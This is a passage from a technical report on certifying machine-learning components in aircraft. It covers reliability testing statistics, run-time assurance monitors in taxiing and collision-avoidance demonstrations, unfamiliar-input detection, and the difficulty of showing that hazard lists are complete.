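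Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined ways to shorten the test. One was to correct each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

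Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed to show that a system rarely fails. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and vote on the answer. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of failure per hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testers could establish independence only by measuring how often the programs fail together, which would take as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

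Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier beliefs. If engineers start with no relevant knowledge and a system runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

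Littlewood and Strigini also described diminishing returns from correcting faults. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, probably because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. In a study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

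These arguments still hold for a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they matter less for a level C detector, whose target is 10⁻⁵ per hour. That falls within the range Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability", between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Statistical testing can therefore give useful evidence for the functions that the draft aviation standard would allow, although accumulating enough hours may take a fleet of aircraft.

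For more critical functions, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that it does not need such reliable software. They mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, even though it recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

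### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not use anything engineers learned during development. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify so much detail, and when failures are rare, the unjustified details may determine the result.

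Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal. The method then finds the prior distribution that agrees with this statement but gives the least favourable conclusion. If θ is the prior confidence, ε is the design goal and p is the less demanding limit that engineers want to demonstrate, then after n trials without failure their confidence in p is at least

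θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A system that meets the goal is hardest to distinguish from one that does not when both are very close to the limit.

Suppose the runway detector's design goal is one miss in a million approaches, and engineers want 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most one in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the detector meets its goal | Failure-free approaches needed |
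|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

Strong prior evidence shortens the test to a quarter of the 30,000 approaches that the rule of three requires, while weak evidence lengthens it. This method cannot support a limit better than the design goal, however long the test, because the engineers offered no evidence for a better limit.

The added assumption is that the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues, who studied autonomous cars, suggested basing this confidence partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally. A landing system with a conventional monitor might have similar evidence, but the detector alone does not. If engineers based 90% confidence on the detector's test images and then included those images in n, they would count the same evidence twice.

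Failures greatly increase the testing this method requires. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, supporting the claim after a single fatal accident took 3.9 billion miles in total, compared with 1.15 billion for a method that initially treated all failure rates as equally likely.

Changes to the system or its surroundings also increase the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, enough to support their claim, before its manufacturer released a new version. The new version would need another 19 million miles if engineers were 99% sure it was at least as safe as the old one, and another 170 million if they were only 80% sure. A manufacturer that retrains a runway detector would also have to work out how much more testing the detector needs.

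The records must also contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad compared records that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers with records that only count failures. In one case, an assessor who knew the type of a single failure lost all confidence in the system, and no amount of further success could restore it, because the assessor could not rule out that every sufficiently reliable system would almost never fail in that way. When the record omitted the type, the same assessor could eventually regain confidence. The less detailed record therefore led to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method was meant to be cautious. A log of runway detector failures should at least separate missed runways from false detections.

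*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may not be independent, which would suit images or approaches recorded close together.

### Simulation and searches for rare failures

A single computer simulating one approach a minute would finish 30,000 approaches in three weeks. But engineers have to assume that the simulator reproduces everything that affects the detector. Suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that it omits a condition that would push the failure rate above the target. That chance would still be one in ten after a million successful simulated approaches, because none of them would have included the missing condition.

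In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper. They wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that engineers' confidence then depended more on whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the program judging the results could recognise a wrong answer. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

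Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated approaches needed by concentrating on difficult conditions. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is hazy, and the detector misses the runway on a tenth of those but never otherwise. Its overall miss rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated approaches would produce about one miss. If testers instead make half of the 10,000 approaches hazy, they will see about 500 misses. Haze is now 500 times too common, so they count each miss as 1/500 of a miss. This gives the correct rate of one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 4%, compared with 100% for ordinary simulation.

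The correction assumes that testers know how common haze is in service. If haze actually affects one approach in 100, the true miss rate is ten times their estimate. Importance sampling also does not help with a condthat the simulator cannot produce.

Durand and colleagues combined importance sampling with a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail. After each round of simulated images, their program updated the surrogate and used it to choose the next images, mostly near the boundary between success and failure. They varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and stopped after 33 rounds to keep the example short. They estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They suggested that the detector would meet the limit if it were used only within two nautical miles of the runway.

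This method needs far fewer tests because it assumes that the detector behaves similarly at similar distances and angles. It could miss a narrow region of failure between the tested points, like the one in the three-unit network. The estimate and the limit are also in different units. The estimate is the chance of failure at one randomly chosen distance and angle, but an aircraft on approach passes through a range of distances. If the detector always failed between 3.9 and 4 nautical miles, few of the random points would fall there, but every approach from farther out would include a failure.

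Other programs search for failures without estimating how common they are. Adaptive stress testing, for example, uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to find likely sequences of events that lead to failure. Engineers can then study and correct the failures it finds. But if the search finds none, they can't draw a conclusion about the failure rate unless they know how likely the search was to find a failure that existed.

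### Conditions that the tests leave out

All the failure rates in this section assume that conditions occur as often in testing as they will in service, or that testers know the difference and correct for it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability always depends on its environment, and that engineers then had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A test set designed to cover every combination of conditions is good for finding faults, but the share of those tests that a system fails is not its failure rate in service.

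A simple calculation shows how much an omission can matter. If a fraction s of approaches in service are of a kind that the tests left out, the detector might fail on all of them. After n failure-free tests, the limit on its overall failure rate is therefore about

s + (1 − s) × 3/n

Suppose testers complete 30,000 approaches without a failure, all in summer, but 4% of the airline's approaches are in snow. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate for approaches like those tested. The limit for all the airline's approaches is just over 4%, because the tests don't rule out failure on every approach in snow, and more summer flights would hardly lower it.

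Even a perfectly representative test will probably miss very rare conditions. If a particular reflection from wet ground occurs on one approach in 100,000, a test of 30,000 randomly chosen approaches has a 74% chance of missing it. The detector could fail every time the reflection occurs and still meet its target of one failure in 10,000. A fleet making a million approaches a year would then encounter the failure about ten times.

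## Limiting in flight what was not foreseen

A runway detector can pass every test and still fail whenever a rare reflection appears. Engineers can limit the harm without knowing about the reflection. They add a monitor that detects when the aircraft is getting into danger, and a simpler system that takes over in time to prevent an accident. They assure both by conventional methods. This arrangement, called run-time assurance, can work whether the cause of the failure is a wrong label, an unusual runway or a rounding error.

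### How it works

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, divide run-time assurance into four functions. In an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a taxiway, they might work as follows:

1. Input checks confirm that the sensor data are valid before the monitor and the fallback use them.
2. The monitor compares the aircraft's position with a safety limit, such as the edge of the taxiway.
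3. If the aircraft gets too close to the limit, the decision logic disconnects the network.
4. The fallback brings the aircraft to a safe state, here by braking to a stop.

The idea of limiting unforeseen behaviour in flight predates neural networks in aviation. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to work on control systems in 1998. They describe the revision of a 2017 standard that applies it to unmanned aircraft with functions too complex for conventional assurance.

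Some military aircraft already carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system recovered it. The system needed to detect only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

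Engineers can also limit a learned component's commands instead of disconnecting it. One method, the control barrier function, restricts how quickly the aircraft may approach a limit. For example, if the remaining distance may shrink by at most a fifth per second, an aircraft 5 metres from the limit can move towards it at up to 1 metre per second, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second once it is 1 metre away. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

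### When the fallback must take over

The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a taxiway is 23 metres wide and an aircraft's outer wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft. The wheels leave the pavement when the middle of the aircraft is 6.5 metres from the taxiway's centre line. A faulty network steers the aircraft away from that line at an angle of 5°. The system takes one second to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, and the measured position may be wrong by 1 metre.

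The aircraft travels v + v²/4 metres while reacting and braking from a speed v. Its sideways drift is this distance multiplied by sin 5° (about 0.087). Engineers subtract the drift and the measurement error from 6.5 metres to find the offset at which the fallback must take over.

| | At 10 m/s | At 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled while reacting | 10 m | 5 m |
| Braking distance | 25 m | 6.25 m |
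| Sideways drift before stopping | 3.1 m | 1.0 m |
| Fallback takes over at an offset of | 2.4 m | 4.5 m |

At the lower speed, the network can steer over a wider strip of the taxiway. If the network could turn the aircraft 10° off course, the aircraft would drift 6.1 metres before stopping from 10 metres per second. Even an aircraft on the centre line might then not stop in time, so engineers would have to impose a lower speed from the start.

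Engineers also have to decide when to give control back to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the offset fell below 2.4 metres, the system might keep switching back and forth. Engineers could prevent this by requiring the offset to fall further first, for example below 1.5 metres.

### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace built a system like this with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The company used Boeing's platform for autonomous taxiing. The network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line.

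Cofer describes three monitors that made their own estimates of this distance. The preferred monitor used GPS velocity. Another found the centre line in the camera image using conventional edge and pattern detection, and was used when GPS was unavailable or less accurate. The third used acceleration measurements when neither of the others was available, but it could fill only short gaps because small errors accumulate quickly. For example, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the estimated position wrong by 2 metres after 20 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

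The system let the aircraft continue normally, slowed it or halted it, depending on where it would stop. Slowing it shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selected monitors and actions, along with proofs that the software was correct.

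To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained two versions of the network badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe. This was a reasonable test of protection against an unknown fault, because the GPS monitor does not depend on what is wrong with the network. However, both versions had the same kind of fault, and Cofer gives no count of missed or false alarms.

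DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes trials on a small aircraft by Boeing, Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the contractor SGT. Their combined systems detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera's view. The programme manager said important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world.

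### The collision-avoidance flight test

The next demonstration used a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained it over about a million simulated encounters. When another aircraft came into conflict, the network took less than 60 milliseconds to plan a route of 20 points covering the next 400 seconds.

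In more than 10,000 further simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed a separate safety layer. Boeing demonstrated it on a full-sized Cessna 208 in Washington state in 2021.

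*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines a flight test for which Collins supplied the safety layer. The test aircraft received another aircraft's position by radio. After an alert, the network and a backup planner each proposed a route. Collins's software predicted where both aircraft would go, checked whether each route would keep them far enough apart, and chose one. Unlike the taxiing system, this software can reject a bad plan before the aircraft follows it.

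The engineers tested the system with ordinary encounters from various directions, a deliberately defective network and a moving area of bad weather. They also had it replan to extend its check further ahead. The abstract of *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* describes the result as a guarantee that unintended behaviours were absent. But Cofer's presentation does not report how many encounters the engineers flew, how often the software rejected the network's plan, or how often it did so unnecessarily. Without those figures, the flight test shows that the arrangement can work in an aircraft, but not how reliable it is.

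The safety layer also could not have prevented every failed encounter in Boeing's simulations, because the backup planner cannot avoid a conflict once no safe route remains. An earlier part of the system has to raise the alert before then.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The monitors described so far check whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit. A monitor can also check whether the network's input resembles its training data. This can give an early warning, but it can also flag safe images and miss dangerous ones.

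| Situation | Safety-limit monitor | Unfamiliar-input monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New camera changes the colours, but the detector finds the runway correctly | No alarm | False alarm |
| Ordinary-looking image, but the detector misplaces the runway by 40 m | Alarm, if another sensor gives a good enough position | Missed alarm |
| Detector outlines an unfamiliar warehouse roof | Alarm, if the system has the runway's true position | Alarm |

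In the taxiing demonstration, the monitor for unfamiliar images had a limited role. Its result helped determine when the system would resume after slowing down or halting.

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos evaluates a method called conformal anomaly detection on airport images and other data. Developers first score a set of familiar images by how unusual each one is. The monitor then scores each new image in the same way and raises an alarm if the image is more unusual than, for example, 99% of the familiar ones. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 1% for images from the same distribution, but it does not limit how many dangerous images the monitor misses.

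A false alarm rate of 1% per image is high in flight, because the 1,200 images from a two-minute approach would produce 12 false alarms on average. Developers could reduce the number of false alarms by setting the alarm to trigger only for the most unusual 0.1% of images, but it would then miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per approach may be too high if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose the detector is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these cases but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal approaches. In a million approaches, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous cases and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and crews might start to ignore the alarms.

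### When familiar data hide a change

*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* (2026) concerns changes in how a system behaves that leave the distribution of its data the same. For example, worn brakes might slow a taxiing aircraft less than they should while its speed and brake pressure both stay within their usual ranges. A detector that looks for unusual values could miss this dangerous change.

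The researchers built eight sets of test data with such changes and found that existing detectors did much worse on them. They also found that two common scoring practices had exaggerated detectors' performance. One is point adjustment, which counts a whole period of abnormal behaviour as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. For example, if a fault lasts 100 seconds and the detector raises an alarm only in the 90th, all 100 seconds count as detected, although the alarm may have come too late to help. The other is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data. With both practices, even methods that had learned nothing could match or beat established detectors.

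The researchers' own method derives a model of how the system should behave and checks whether new measurements fit it. It outperformed the other detectors on all eight data sets. The data were measurements over time, not images, so the results apply more directly to a monitor of brakes or engines than to one that checks the runway detector's camera images.

A change of this kind can also defeat a safety-limit monitor. Suppose ice halves the braking in the taxiing example. From 10 metres per second, the aircraft travels 60 metres before stopping and drifts 5.2 metres sideways as it does so. If the fallback takes over at 2.4 metres from the centre line, as planned, the aircraft stops 7.6 metres from the line, with its outer wheels about a metre off the pavement. The monitor and the brakes both worked as designed, but the engineers had not allowed for ice.

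### Does this guarantee that nothing unintended happens?

Cofer accepts that the network may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. In the taxiing example, the aircraft could weave 2 metres to either side of the centre line without triggering the fallback. This would be unintended even if it were harmless. Run-time assurance can at most guarantee that unintended behaviour does not become hazardous, and only if several conditions hold.

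The system must be able to observe whether the safety limit is being met. Brat and Pai recommend that engineers specify every monitored variable and make sure it is observable. For the runway detector, a monitor could compare the reported runway with a GPS position and a database of runway coordinates. The comparison would easily expose a runway reported on a warehouse roof. But if GPS and the database could together be wrong by 6 metres, the monitor could not reliably enforce the 5-metre limit in the earlier example.

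The fallback must be safe from every state in which it might take over. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although stopping on an active runway creates another danger. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so the system might blank the outline and signal the pilot to climb away. An aircraft descending at 3.7 metres per second loses 11 metres if the pilot takes three seconds to respond. If it loses another 10 metres before it starts to climb, a warning less than 21 metres above the ground comes too late.

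Whatever makes the network fail must not also disable the monitor. Low sun could affect both the network and the conventional vision monitor, because both use camera images. The monitor and fallback also have to be simpler than the network, or they will be just as hard to verify, which Cofer himself lists as a potential problem. A conventional program that could recognise any runway in an image would make the learned detector unnecessary, so a practical monitor has to rely on other information, such as position.

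Finally, engineers need a suitable monitor and a fallback for every condition in which the network operates, which Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. But part of the completeness problem remains, because the designers choose which dimensions describe the conditions. As with the parameters of the operational design domain, coverage can appear complete when they have left out a relevant dimension, such as ice.

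A supporter can reply that this list is much shorter than a list of everything that might confuse a network, and is written in ordinary engineering terms. "The aircraft must stay on the taxiway" covers glare, tyre marks and reflections that nobody has imagined. Pilots and brake engineers can review the list without understanding the network's weights, and they have long experience of ice and worn brakes. The argument is strong in the case of taxiing, where the limit is easy to measure and stopping is usually safe. It is weaker for the runway detector, because some of the detector's dangerous errors are hard to observe and its fallback depends on height and on the pilot.

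### How much credit the monitor earns

Run-time assurance could make it easier to update learned components. According to Cofer, one goal of the standard that Nagarajan and colleagues discuss is to let a manufacturer improve the complex function without recertifying the whole unmanned aircraft, if the FAA accepts the monitors and architecture. The monitors and fallback would have to meet the assurance level that the complex function requires.

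Brat and Pai state, however, that run-time assurance does not replace the work of assuring the function it protects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system, although run-time monitors are among the methods under study for meeting EASA's objectives.

The FAA-sponsored final report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how a system should respond when something goes wrong). The report's recommendations include new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI systems.

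## Can anyone show that the list of sources is complete

A monitor can limit the harm from a failure that nobody foresaw, but its designers still have to know which hazards to guard against and which conditions, such as ice, could make it fail. Developers also rely on lists of such hazards and conditions when they write requirements, collect images, choose properties to prove and plan tests. To claim that these lists are complete, they have to show that no relevant hazard or source is missing from the analysis.

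### The argument a developer would need

A full argument would run as follows:

1. The developers have identified every hazard to which the learned component could contribute.
2. For each hazard, they have identified every source of unintended behaviour that could lead to it.
3. For each source, they have a mitigation, which is a measure that removes the source or limits its effect.
4. They have shown that each mitigation works.

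If all four statements are true, and the mitigations do not interfere with one another, the developers have acceptably controlled the component's unintended behaviour.

Reviewers can check the statements about mitigations one by one. If the developers name 50 sources, a reviewer can look for a mitigation for each and examine the evidence that it works. That evidence will be imperfect, because a proof covers only the stated inputs, a test can show only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, and a monitor works only if it can observe the danger. Even if each of the 50 mitigations has a 99% chance of working, and these chances are independent, the chance that all 50 work is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A mitigation can also create a new source of unintended behaviour, for example when developers discard images of worn runways while cleaning their data.

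The statements about hazards and sources are harder to support because each depends on a list being complete. One overlooked item makes the statement false, and reviewers have no full list to check against.

An overlooked source may do no harm if a monitor can catch its effect, but an overlooked hazard is worse because nobody will have designed a monitor for it.

### Classes that are complete by definition

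Some classifications are complete by definition. The hazard contribution modes cover every hazardous output because every output is either expected or unexpected, and either accurate or in error. But "unexpected" means only that the developers did not anticipate the output, so including this category makes the classification complete without helping them work out what to look for.

Smith and colleagues, who devised the modes, say their scheme is "not intended to be complete" and describe it as a guide to systematic thinking. They also provide a template for a safety argument. At the top level, developers argue that they have managed the component's contribution to hazards because they have managed each mode, which is sound if the modes cover everything. At a lower level, developers have to show that they have mitigated each identified cause of a mode. Even if the modes are complete, the argument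 leaves out any cause that nobody has identified.

The same gap can appear in a list of operating conditions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a promising approach in which developers divide the operating domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios. It also states that data can never fully specify a learned component, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The catalogue can still be exhaustive, because a scenario called "landing on a wet runway" includes every wet runway, even one with a reflection that nobody has photographed.

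A class can be useful even if we don't know all its members, as long as one remedy works for all of them. For example, a position monitor may work for every kind of false runway.

### How much hazard analysts miss

Some supporters of hazard analysis methods make strong claims for them. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. In STPA, analysts treat an accident as a loss of control. For each command in the system, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late or cut short. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems that depend heavily on software.

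Comparing the results of two methods shows how much each can miss. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to the same car system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond.

| Hazards | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by STPA | 22 |
| Found by FMEA | 21 |
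| Found by both | 13 |
| Found only by STPA | 9 |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 |
| Found in total | 30 |

Each method missed more than a quarter of the combined total. One hazard that only STPA found was incorrect input from the object-detection system, which the analysts rated catastrophic. A manufacturer planning to use a learned detector would need to identify that hazard.

Both methods may also have missed hazards involving human error. Neither found any, and Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input. But the system relies on the driver to respond to warnings, and a driver who has had many false warnings might ignore a real one.

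Two teams using similar methods can also produce different hazard lists. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military land vehicle. The contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work. One auditor compared the lists midway through the assessment, and another compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

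| Hazards | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Found by contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Found by contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found in total | 64 | 46 |

Midway, only about a third of the hazards were on both lists. Some of the differences came from the contractors' designs, but others were simple omissions. Only contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. The lists agreed much more by the end, partly because the customer had dropped some optional features that had their own hazards.

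The contractors also disagreed about severity, sometimes for good reasons, such as one design using more toxic materials. They gave the same rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and in two cases one chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". A hazard can therefore be on the list and still receive too little attention.

Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas, who checked analysts' results against accident reports. A hazard and operability study, in which a team asks how each part of a system might deviate from its design, found 71% of the hazards in those reports. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

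None of these studies involved a learned aircraft component, so the percentages may not apply to a runway detector. But the studies do show that competent people overlook hazards even in systems that are easier to understand than a neural network.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch, tag and release some animals. If half the animals in a later catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

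Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 30 represent a total of about 60. In general, the estimate is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers each team found and N₁₂ is the number found by both. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are still missing.

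Caseley and colleagues applied this formula to the hazards the two contractors had found. Midway, it gave an estimate of about 84 hazards, 20 more than the contractors had found. At the end, the estimate was about 47, one more than they had found.

For the car system, the same formula gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 35.5 hazards, so five or six would be missing. This estimate depends on how people match the two lists. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. If each of those FMEA pairs counts as one hazard, FMEA found 19 hazards and the methods shared 11, so the estimate rises to 38, with eight missing.

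A more serious problem is the assumption that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In the next example, there are 150 hazards, and both teams find every easy one. Team A finds one in six of the hard ones and team B finds one in eleven, so about one in 66 hard hazards appears on both lists.

| Hazards | Actual number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
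|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Hard | 132 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The teams' results are the same as before, so the estimate is again 60, with 10 missing. In fact 100 are missing. The teams cannot tell from their own counts whether the true total is 60 or 150.

The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards. The two contractors used the same standard and similar methods, including checklists, so some of their agreement may reflect shared habits. That makes the estimate of one missing hazard better treated as a minimum. Teams that look in different places cause the opposite error. If one team studies only the training images and the other only the flight computer, their lists may barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

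The National Academies recommend having several teams write requirements independently, and describe good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This is sensible if the teams have different backgrounds. But if all the teams have worked only with images of single-runway airports, they might all omit parallel runways and still agree almost perfectly.

### The chance that the next anomaly is new

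Capture-recapture estimates only how many items are missing from a list. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often new items will turn up.

Suppose an airline records 200 anomalies, occasions when the runway detector's output clearly disagreed with the aircraft's GPS position. Engineers sort them by kind, such as "missed wet runway" or "outlined a road". Twelve kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is

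12 / 200 = 6%

To see why, imagine removing one anomaly from the log and comparing it with the other 199. It would look new only if its kind had occurred once. This is true of 12 of the 200 anomalies, or 6%.

Engineers can turn the estimate into a rate. If the detector produces one anomaly in 1,000 approaches, about 6 in 100,000 approaches will have an anomaly of an unrecorded kind. In a year, a fleet that makes a million approaches would then have about 60 such anomalies.

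This estimate is more useful for planning than just admitting that the list may be incomplete, but it does not show how many kinds are missing. The 6% might consist of 12 kinds that each account for 0.5% of anomalies, or 600 kinds that each account for 0.01%. The estimate also does not measure severity, so the next new kind could be harmless or could cause an accident.

The result also depends on how engineers define a kind. If a striped roof and a striped hangar door each caused one anomaly, engineers might count them as two kinds or one. Counting them as one would leave ten kinds that occurred once and reduce the estimate to 5%. The log also leaves out errors too small to detect by comparison with GPS.

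If every kind in the log had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but the log could still be incomplete. A kind that accounts for one anomaly in 10,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from a log of 200 anomalies.

Finally, the estimate assumes that future anomalies will resemble past ones. The National Academies similarly note that developers test monitors for unfamiliar inputs on known examples, but cannot check before deployment whether these represent the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in service. Developers also usually train the model on each new kind of input they find, so the log soon describes an earlier version of the model.

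### Overarching Properties

Developers who cannot show that a list of sources is complete may look for another basis for approval. An FAA workshop in December 2015 began work on three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains for NASA:

- **Intent:** the written account of the intended behaviour is correct and complete compared with what the stakeholders want.
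- **Correctness:** the product does what the written account says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** as described earlier, nothing extra in the product does unacceptable harm.

If a product has all three properties, an authority can approve it with confidence. The working group first tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has them. Case studies in 2018 showed deficiencies in those criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments, in which the applicant gives reasons for believing that the product has each property.

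This approach gives applicants more freedom, but it still depends on completeness. Intent requires a complete account of what the stakeholders want, and applicants may assume that the stakeholders know enough to give one. "Foreseeable operating conditions" means all known conditions, which excludes those that neither the developers nor the regulators know about. Holloway warns that people have more often underestimated than overestimated the range of conditions that can occur. The three properties don't cover the safety assessment, which identifies the hazards, so an applicant could argue well for all three and still rely on an incomplete list of hazards. Holloway also says that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval.

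For ordinary software, engineers can often show that an extra part, such as an unused function in a library, is innocuous, meaning that it cannot affect safety. A neural network has no such part, so applicants have to argue that its unintended behaviours are innocuous, which again raises the question of whether they have considered every behaviour.

### What happened with ADIMA

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the properties to a real learned system, ADIMA, which identifies the devices connected to an aircraft computer from the voltage each device shows at different currents. In the case study, ADIMA has to recognise four colours of LED. It could be used for cabin lighting, at assurance level D, or emergency lighting, at level A. Mistaking one colour for another has no safety effect, but sending LED commands to another kind of device could start a fire.

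The system uses two networks. A classifier identifies the colour, and an autoencoder checks whether the device resembles those in the training data. The autoencoder compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A large difference between the input and the reconstruction suggests that the device is unfamiliar.

The classifier made no errors on the training and validation data, which contained 1,600 measurements from 80 LEDs. When the team connected motors or left a port empty, the classifier always output an LED colour, usually with 100% confidence. The autoencoder detected that these inputs were abnormal, which the classifier could not do alone.

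The team also listed conditions that might affect the measurements, and collected extra data at different temperatures and with different cable lengths. The results showed that the temperature test had included a different type of green LED. Its measurements resembled those of an ordinary blue LED, so the classifier misidentified it and the autoencoder did not flag it.

The mistake was harmless here, but the team apparently discovered it only because the LED happened to be in a test of something else. The mistake also shows a limit on unfamiliar-input monitors. If a new device produces the same measurements as a familiar one, a network cannot distinguish the two using those measurements alone, however much it is trained. Luettig and colleagues conclude that recognising other kinds of device would require more information.

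In their argument for the emergency-lighting version, they marked several defeaters, which are unresolved doubts that could undermine a conclusion. They could not show that they had included every relevant operating condition or every device that someone might connect by mistake, and they had no measure of when they had tested enough. They attributed unintended behaviour to instability, poor generalisation, unfamiliar data, changes in the data over time, and incomplete data or operating conditions. For innocuity, they recorded that the developers were unsure they had covered every potential source.

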